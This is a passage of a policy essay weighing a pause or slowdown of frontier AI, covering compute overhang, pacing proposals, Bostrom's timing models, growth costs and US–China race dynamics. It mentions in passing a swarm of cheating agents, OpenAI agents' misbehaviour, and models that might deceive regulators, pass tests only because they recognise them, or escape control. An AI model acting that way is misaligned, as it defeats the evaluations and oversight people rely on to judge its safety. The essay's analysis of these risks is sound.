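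Estimates of how much time they need vary widely. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The essay *We're not ready* (2023) says even decades might not be enough.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. A pause supplies only the restraint. Researchers still have to make progress in safety, and without good evaluation nobody knows when to stop or when to start again.

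### An overhang when the pause ends

Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. For example, chip makers keep improving their products while AI companies are not training new models. When the pause ends, the companies can train much larger models than before, skipping the sizes in between. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find the faults in each model before building a slightly more capable one.

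Suppose the compute a company can afford for one training run doubles each year, and a pause lasts three years. The table shows the compute used in the largest run at each point, as a multiple of the last run before the pause.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Three-year pause, then no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
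| Three-year pause, then a limit that doubles every six months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

With three doublings, a pause with no limits afterwards ends in an eightfold jump. If better training methods also made each unit of compute 1.5 times as effective every year, the jump would be 27-fold.

However, the model of size 8 arrives no sooner than it would have without a pause. Because of the overhang, researchers lose the chance to study the models of sizes 2 and 4 first. A shorter pause would also produce a smaller jump. After six months, the minimum pause the 2023 letter called for, the jump would be only about 1.4-fold, so overhang is a weak objection to a pause that short.

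Governments can shrink the jump by limiting chips or the size of training runs. If affordable compute grew by 25% a year during the pause instead of doubling, the jump after three years would be slightly less than twofold. Governments could also raise the permitted size in steps, as in the last row of the table, where training takes three years to catch up. A reply to Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) calls the overhang objection a straw man, on the grounds that nobody was proposing to pause and then remove all limits.

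That answers the objection only if governments keep to the plan. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that the United States might notice China catching up and end the pause early, which would release the overhang after all.

No industry-wide pause on training has ever taken place, so nobody has measured an overhang of this kind. Companies that expected a pause to end might stockpile chips. But *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in investment. If so, there would be fewer new chips to use when the pause ended.

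A pause that stops only large training runs may do little, because researchers keep finding better methods. Lifland reports modelling in which pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, was delayed by six weeks while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. This result makes PauseAI's willingness to restrict the publication of training methods look less excessive.

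### Safety research without stronger models

Researchers usually test a safety method by applying it to a model and looking for failures. During a pause they can't test the method on stronger models, so they may spend years perfecting a technique that fails on the next generation. Belrose also expected governments to require advance approval of safety research, in case it made models more capable. That could slow safety work the way drug regulation slows medical research.

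The July attack is some evidence for this mechanism, because nobody could have studied a swarm of cheating agents before models could form one.

But researchers still seem to have plenty to study. Alexander informally asked a handful of alignment researchers in 2023, and they said GPT-4 still gave them enough work. That is a tiny sample, but the backlog is probably longer now, since investigators have struggled to work through the incidents of 2026. Some people compare aligning future AI by studying today's models to making jet airliners safe by studying propeller planes, but developers cannot yet show that even today's models are safe.

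Extra time would probably become less valuable as a pause went on. Researchers might learn a great deal from current models in the first year and very little in the tenth. This is a good argument for letting capabilities rise a little once researchers understand the models they have, but not for continuing AI development at its 2026 speed.

### Work that moves out of sight

A pause would restrain only the developers who obey it. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would open in the countries that paused, using computers abroad to avoid detection, and that the least cautious researchers would take jobs, possibly remote ones, with companies in countries that had not paused. Other firms would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building a model with fewer parameters that uses them more efficiently. PauseAI's draft partly closes this loophole by also counting training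 compute and expected capabilities. If governments exempted their own military projects, the most advanced work could continue in secret.

Secrecy would harm safety even if the people involved were careful. The public knows the details of the July attack because OpenAI let outside investigators in. A secret military project might have a similar incident and not disclose it, while independent researchers kept studying old public models.

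Secrecy would also slow the work. Frontier training needs large numbers of chips in one place, which are hard to hide, and a secret project can't hire openly or learn from millions of customers. A pause that some developers secretly evaded could therefore still delay dangerous AI. Whether it made the world safer would depend on whether it slowed dangerous development more than it slowed safety research.

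Hiding AI training gets easier with time, because chips improve and training methods become more efficient. Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop working for more than a few years without a diplomatic miracle or coercion, but could imagine one delaying AI by a few decades. An online forecasting tool put transformative AI at 2040, and the most drastic compute limits Alexander tried moved that date to 2070. The tool is a rough guide at best, but 30 years would be a very long delay by the standards of anyone in this debate.

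### A pause that comes too early

If a government stops development before models are dangerous, nothing terrible happens and people mainly see the downsides of stopping. Companies that lost money can say the warnings were false. Legislators are then less willing to act when a more dangerous model arrives. A company that pauses alone also uses up its lead over competitors and may have none left when it needs to stop.

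The closest evidence comes from other emergencies and is mixed. Restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic caused a backlash that may make them harder to impose again, but governments can reuse methods developed in the rush to produce vaccines. An AI pause would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown, since people could keep using existing models.

Supporters of an early pause think the first attempt would make a second one easier. Inspectors would learn how to count chips, and officials would find out which rules companies can evade. Trying all this for the first time in a crisis would be risky. Stopping also takes time, so a government that waits for the last safe moment may miss it. Timing a pause that precisely, known as a "surgical pause", would require better evaluations than anyone has yet demonstrated.

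Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that an early pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Barnett's precedents include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and the rules that nearly stopped nuclear power plant construction for decades. Manheim doubted that a policy would survive once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

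A pause could collapse because voters turn against it, or become impossible to lift because an agency keeps it going out of habit. Both worries are reasonable, but they call for different precautions, and critics who raise both should say which they think is more likely.

### A full stop or a steady slowdown

A steady slowdown is meant to avoid most of these problems. Governments could, for example, slow development so that as much progress as developers made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Researchers would keep getting slightly better models to study, there would be no large overhang, and nobody would have to choose the perfect moment to stop. The slowdown could continue until superintelligence arrived.

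In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which would let governments speed up or slow down development depending on how well society is coping, but admits that nobody yet knows how to do this.

People who favour a full stop answer that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment. A pause is simpler for a government to write into law and enforce. If researchers turn out to need stronger models, the government can lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. A pause also has most of the benefits of a slowdown, such as more time for research and for society to adapt.

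The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h is not enough if the driver doesn't know where the edge is. He wrote this about Amodei's first essay, and after reading the second he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

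What changed Häggström's mind was a waiting period. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of compute that companies devote to making models more capable. The AI Futures Project has estimated what each would achieve:

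| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period for every new model (Lifland) | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period for every new model (Lifland) | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement |

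These estimates are very uncertain, and the forecasters who made them have changed their dates a lot in 2026. If they are roughly right, the waiting periods would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The compute cap might, but Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough, and would use that time to set up something more durable.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The plan relies on a deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox point out in their introduction to an interview about the plan that life would still change faster than in any earlier period, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

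A pause and a slowdown can be combined. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Another possibility is to advance in steps, halting after each one until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most capable models. Development would then be paused in most months but would still advance slowly over twenty years.

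### When a pause should end

A minimum period, as in the 2023 letter, is easy to check, but its end doesn't show that AI is safe. Waiting for a regulator and its rules, as Manheim and the Sanders-Casar bill propose, is useful if the regulator is competent and the models can't deceive it. PauseAI's condition, knowing how to build the systems safely, is closest to what people want, but it is the hardest to judge whether it has been met.

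*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a more specific scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research when a model fails. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work. They all analyse the problem, take precautions, and resume only when they have met agreed conditions. Because each pause has a known cause, it is easier to say what would end it. The scheme works only if the tests detect the danger, so it would miss a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

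Critics of a pause often ask how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and supporters can reply by asking how anyone knows that it is safe to continue. The reply is fair as a point about evidence, because if researchers can't tell whether the next model would be safe, they can't tell during a race either. Continued development does produce some evidence that would be unavailable during a pause, such as the July attack, but that evidence helps only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

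However, development continues unless someone stops it, while ending a pause requires officials to make a decision they could later be blamed for. Belrose feared that this decision would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

A government could reduce this problem by agreeing on the standard of proof beforehand. The *FLI open letter* of 2023 called for well-justified confidence that a system's risks would be manageable, with more confidence for systems that could have larger effects. METR's October review shows how demanding such a standard could be. Its reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low but thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Training could therefore resume under a rule that required only a low estimate of risk, but not under one that required developers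 to rule out misalignment.

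## What delay would cost

A demanding standard of proof would make a pause longer, and if advanced AI would cure diseases, some of the people who die during the pause would otherwise have lived. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow down. Whether that is right depends heavily on whose interests count, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different answers by counting different people.

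### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom weighed delay against existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He concluded that a utilitarian could accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

If a civilisation that spread through space could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would gain about as much.

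Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, lists the assumptions this result requires. Two colonised galaxies must be twice as good as one. Painlessly replacing everyone alive with other people who carried on their work must be no loss. The distant future must count as much as the present, and a very long wait must not change how good the eventual civilisation would be. Barnett thinks the last assumption is especially weak, because if human values are fragile enough for misaligned AI to destroy them, they could also drift over a million years of ordinary history.

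That objection has little force against a five-year pause, and anyone who gives future generations much weight will accept a short delay for even a tiny cut in risk. But even this view limits how long a delay is worthwhile, because people who wait for superintelligence remain exposed to wars and pandemics that it might have prevented. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, a year's wait would have to cut a 20% risk from AI by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile.

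### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure comes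 mainly from the assumption about ageing.

The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
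| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under the formula behind these numbers, people should launch once the risk has fallen to a threshold of (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. The wait is then only a few months if the risk starts at 20%, but over nine years if it starts at 50%.

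The result is very sensitive to m0, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But real deaths are concentrated in old age, and the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With 0.75% in the formula, the threshold falls from 19% to 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since people now alive would be getting older, but still much closer to ten years than to eight months. The model therefore appears to favor short waits at moderate levels of risk in large part because it assumes a constant death rate.

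Bostrom also discounts future years by 3% a year, and assumes that life after success is twice as good and that people value extra years less as their lives get longer. Together, these changes lengthen the eight-month wait to 1.1 years and shorten the 9.4-year wait to 8.4 years.

Bostrom also considers cases where safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI to study. In one scenario, they already have such a system, and safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, and less than four months if it is 5%. When people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to get there quickly and then pause before deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy is close to the surgical pause that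 others discussed in 2023, and it depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed.

People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and healthy. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the optimal delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom writes that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also notes that good anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence would make longer delays attractive, because most people could survive the wait. If researchers became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. A critic in the discussion under the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how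 likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change his conclusions.

### How much safety a year of waiting has to buy

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose success would save everyone alive, disaster would kill everyone, and 0.75% of people die each year. If developers launch now with a risk p of disaster, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − p. If they wait a year, 0.75% of people die first and the others face a lower risk. Waiting saves as many lives on average as launching now if it reduces the risk by about 0.75% × (1 − p). At a 20% risk, that is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%.

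The same calculation can be done in lives. About 62 million people die during the year of delay, but a fifth of them would have died in the disaster anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is about 50 million lives. Reducing the chance of a disaster that kills more than eight billion people by 0.6 percentage points saves about the same number on average.

This table shows how the required cut, in percentage points, changes with the assumptions.

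| Assumption | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success saves everyone now alive | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Success saves a quarter of those who would otherwise die | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Future people count, so ten times as many lives are at stake | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Success saves everyone, with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

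Success might save only some people because treatments fail, poor countries cannot afford them, or people still die in accidents and wars. Delay would then cause fewer deaths, but a slow rollout would not reduce those deaths in the same way. If a cure takes ten years to reach everyone after launch, launching it a year later still means it reaches everyone a year later.

The row for future people assumes they lose nothing by being born into a slightly later civilisation. If a thousand times as many lives are at stake, rather than ten times as many, the required cut in a 20% risk is 0.0006 percentage points.

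If the danger is substantial, even a small reduction in risk would justify a short pause. A two-year pause would have to lower a 20% risk by about 1.2 percentage points, and Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Lowering the risk from 20% to 15% would justify a pause of about eight years.

For someone who thinks the risk is 1%, however, a year's delay has to remove about three-quarters of that risk to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is below about 0.74%, a year's delay loses more lives than it could save, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. People who value these lives equally can therefore disagree completely about a pause because they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Nobody can measure that probability to within half a percentage point, so the calculation shows what a supporter of delay needs to believe, but not whether the belief is true.

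### Is it like surgery?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive want more than long, healthy lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit compared the paper's analysis to deciding on an operation without asking the patient.

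Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of ethics at a time and did not endorse this view as the whole truth. He agreed that love for one's children is a reason to wait, but said that people who love their elderly parents also have a reason to hurry. He added that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the odds.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Bostrom's choice of values had settled the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in the future, so his assumption describes actual policy less badly than the opposite one. Habryka answered, persuasively, that caring less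 about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

The surgery comparison also leaves out who bears the risk. A failed operation kills one patient, who usually agreed to it, while a failed superintelligence would kill people who never agreed, including children with most of their lives ahead of them. The life-expectancy figures omit other outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

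Readers also argued about whether delaying medical progress harms people or only means they miss a benefit. One argued that patients may be right to be angry with a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, but they don't sue, because the scientist hasn't harmed them. Another answered that a government that forces AI companies to stop is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. Anyone who sees delay as only a missed benefit, and thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, will accept more delay than the break-even figures imply.

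Even modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk and safety work that removes 10% of it each year, the best delay rose from eight months to eleven years. People could then still expect about 1,000 more years of life, compared with 1,120 if they were entirely selfish.

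### The cost in growth

Delay would also cost money. The economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off between wealth and safety in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

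Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, with both compounding continuously. Suppose also that people at first value a year of life at six times their annual income. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times their annual income.

If every doubling of income brings the same benefit, people should run the AI for 40 years. By then, incomes will have grown about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction will be about one in three. If each doubling brings only half the benefit of the previous one, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. They should stop sooner in this case because, as they get richer, another doubling benefits them little and they still have a lot to lose by dying.

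In Jones's analysis, the total risk people should tolerate rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because they then gain years of life as well as money. The case for haste is therefore much stronger if AI will bring medical breakthroughs than if it will only make people richer. But the yearly risk in the basic model never falls, so the model leaves out the main reason campaigners want a pause, which is to make AI safer.

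Barnett argues that stopping AI would eventually mean stopping most economic growth. If AI can replace human labour, simple growth models imply that economies could grow about ten times as fast as they do now, and AI would then account for nearly all new technology and improvement in living standards. Barnett compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one invention among many, but most later progress depended on it.

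One reply is that existing AI would remain in use during a pause. Hospitals, factories and offices have barely begun to adapt to the models they already have, and they could keep adapting for years. Companies could also spend the pause improving their products. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them.

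How well this reply works depends on what governments restrict. A rule against larger training runs would not affect most uses of AI. Limiting the supply of chips would make all of them more expensive, including robotics, where developers often train systems in computer simulations. The reply also gets weaker over time, because businesses will eventually have found most of the good uses for the existing models.

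A short pause would mostly postpone wealth. Suppose incomes would grow by 10% a year with new AI and 2% without it. After a two-year pause, people would reach each later income level about a year and a half late. Resuming development would not reverse the deaths caused by the delay, and a permanent pause would also lose most of the wealth.

### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy argues that it might not. In this account, AI progress depends on cheaper chips and on rapidly growing investment, and investors follow momentum and the mood of the market. A pause would break the momentum, and progress would then depend on chips alone. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that the present boom may be the best chance anyone will get.

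But cheaper chips would eventually make up for much of the lost investment. According to Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion when a pause begins would cost about $30 million 10 to 15 years later, even without better methods. The end of the boom could therefore cause a long delay, but hardly a permanent one.

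Under the assumptions of the break-even calculation, a 20-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it reduces a 20% risk to about 7%. The risk would have to fall further once their ageing is taken into account.

Laws could halt AI development for longer than a weak market could. Barnett's examples include Germany, which suspended some nuclear power in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The government meant the suspension to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every German nuclear plant. Governments might also extend an AI pause because developers cannot prove that a new system is safe, or because workers fear for their jobs. Bostrom adds a psychological reason, comparing society to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

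Not every moratorium lasts, however. In 1974, scientists adopted one on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but they soon lifted it. The 2014 US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. Bans on human cloning have lasted much longer, but few people stand to gain much from cloning. Governments and companies would have far stronger reasons to resume AI development.

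Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a pause would become permanent, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares this fear to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. Grace also considers the stakes of regulating too much tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

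This reassurance is weaker because not everyone who wants a pause wants it to end. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. People would use the time to do alignment research, enhance human intelligence, or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

Barnett thinks pausing AI development for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because any country that broke a pause agreement could become enormously rich, and small groups could eventually afford to train dangerous models. If Barnett is right, an endless pause is unlikely, but under one people would lose their freedom as well as the benefits of AI.

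The risk of a permanent pause also depends on who stops. Bostrom points out that a leading company that pauses alone can hold out only until a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international ban is much more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

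## Whether rivals would also stop

A company or country that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. This worry keeps people working even when they dislike where the work is leading. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match or surpass his programming within six months to a year, and writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, other companies' models would still end his career.

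### A game with two players

Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Suppose two rival companies or countries each decide once whether to pause or race. If either races, disaster occurs with probability r and both get 0. If there is no disaster, rivals that made the same choice get 1/2 each, while a lone racer gets 1 and its rival gets 0.

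If both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it gets 1 − r on average and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets (1 − r) / 2.

A mutual pause is stable only if r, the risk of disaster, is at least 0.5. Otherwise 1 − r is more than 0.5, and either side gains by racing while the other pauses. If one side is already racing, the other does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain, because it gets nothing by pausing.

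If the risk is 20%, each side gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.4 if both race. But either side could get 0.8 by racing while the other paused, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

Many people who fear AI put the risk well below 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. A player in this game who believed those figures would still race.

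When r is above 50%, the problem becomes one of trust, because both sides do best by pausing together but neither wants to pause alone. Pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also pause is at least (1 − r) / r, which is 67% when r is 60% and 25% when r is 80%. John Strand, who owns a security company, likewise told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

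### What the game leaves out

In the game, a disaster leaves the side that paused no worse off, because it has already lost. In reality, an AI that escaped control could kill people in both countries. If a disaster is worth −1 to each side instead of 0, a mutual pause becomes stable once the risk of disaster reaches 25%. But if one side races, the other's best response is still to race, as long as two racers are no more dangerous than one.

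Two racers are probably more dangerous than one, since each has a reason to cut corners. Losing to a rival that keeps its AI under control might also be much better than extinction. Suppose such a loss is worth 0.4, and the risk of extinction is 20% with one racer and 50% with two. Pausing while the rival races is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, but racing as well is worth only 0.25. A government that believed this would pause even if its rival did not. But it would still prefer to be the only one racing, so both might keep racing in the hope that the other would pause.

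The game also treats AI as a contest with a single prize, but the less a lead is worth, the less reason countries have to race for it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it.

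The two sides are not equally strong, either. If the United States expected to win a race 80% of the time, it would prefer racing to an equal pause whenever the risk was below 37.5%. China would prefer the pause, so an agreement might have to let the United States keep some of its advantage.

The most important omission is that rivals can watch each other. If inspectors catch a cheater early enough for the other side to resume on equal terms, the cheater gets only what it would have got if both had raced. The last column of the table shows how likely detection must be to remove the incentive to cheat.

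| Risk of disaster | Each side if both pause | Lone racer | Each side if both race | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |

Penalties help too. If the risk is 20%, sanctions that reduce the cheater's payoff by a further 0.2 would lower the required chance of detection from 75% to 50%. An agreement can therefore work with imperfect inspections, but they would have to be nearly perfect to deter a government that thinks the risk is tiny.

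### Rival companies

A government can get the companies in its country out of this game by ordering them all to slow down, but no authority can do that for countries. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what such an order would take in the United States.

The companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as the capabilities of their models or the share of compute they use to develop new ones. Someone would then have to check compliance, whether embedded evaluators, government agencies or the companies themselves. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, including possible antitrust problems, and impose the limits on any company that refused to join.

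In mid-September 2026, Leicht had seen little response from the rest of the industry to the substance of Amodei's ideas. Leicht also warned that if even one major developer stayed outside the agreement, almost as much risk would remain as before. That may overstate the problem, since having fewer companies in the race should reduce the pressure on each of them. Still, whoever breaks a voluntary agreement gains the most from it, and the companies cannot pass a law against breaking it.

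### How far ahead the United States is

No government has authority over both the United States and China, so much of the argument is about how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. The usual way to estimate this is to count the months between the best American model reaching a benchmark score and a Chinese model matching it.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They drew on comparisons between countries by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. If China paused as well, they expected the next closest country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead in research was a few months in late October 2026.

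Such estimates can be wrong in either direction. American companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, so comparing public models may understate the American lead. But benchmarks may also make a country that is good at copying look able to lead. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, that is, to train new models on their outputs. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

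Theft could also wipe out the lead overnight. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the numbers that make up a trained model or the methods used to train it.

Parrack thinks the more important American advantage is in compute, at about nine to one. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is much smaller than 3.5 because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips. (1.9 is about the square root of 3.5, so the diminishing returns resemble those in Cotra's calculation.)

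Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* gives a much longer lead in one of its two possible futures. In that future, the United States closes gaps in its chip controls, acts against distillation, and has a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it does not take these steps, and Chinese companies come close to parity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The 12 to 24 months are a forecast of what the policy would achieve, not a measurement of the current lead, and they come from a company that wants the policy and would gain commercially from it.

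### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei writes that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, if China will not slow down, democracies can delay AI only by the length of their lead.

The same limit applies to a longer, partial slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 12 months, by which time the United States has made six months of progress. The delay is six months, the same as if the United States had stopped completely until China caught up.

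A lead of a few months is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. His plan needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, and he wants to pursue both. That is why, in an essay about slowing down, he also asks the American government to keep advanced chips out of China. If these controls produced the lead in Anthropic's more hopeful scenario, that lead would just about cover the extra year or two.

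Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. The events that later changed his mind are evidence that racing is dangerous, but they did not make China more likely to stop.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway without falling behind China. Because it has so much more compute, it could match China's speed of research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in businesses and the armed forces.

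Racing has also caused delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. This is plausible if the failures came from haste, but some might have happened at any pace.

Parrack acknowledges weaknesses in the compute argument. China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies compete with each other, in which case the nine-to-one ratio would overstate any single American company's advantage. Export controls might fail, and the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it by accident. Such a misjudgment would be easy to make when the lead is a few months and neither side can see the other's best models.

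*America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down without China's agreement, since coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise take the lead. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, a slower American frontier would slow them too. But relying on this would be risky, because a developer that has caught up by copying may have learned enough to continue on its own.

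Lifland reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far more than the US lead provides, so the United States probably has to reach a deal with China. Pausing first would partly be meant to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down by other means.

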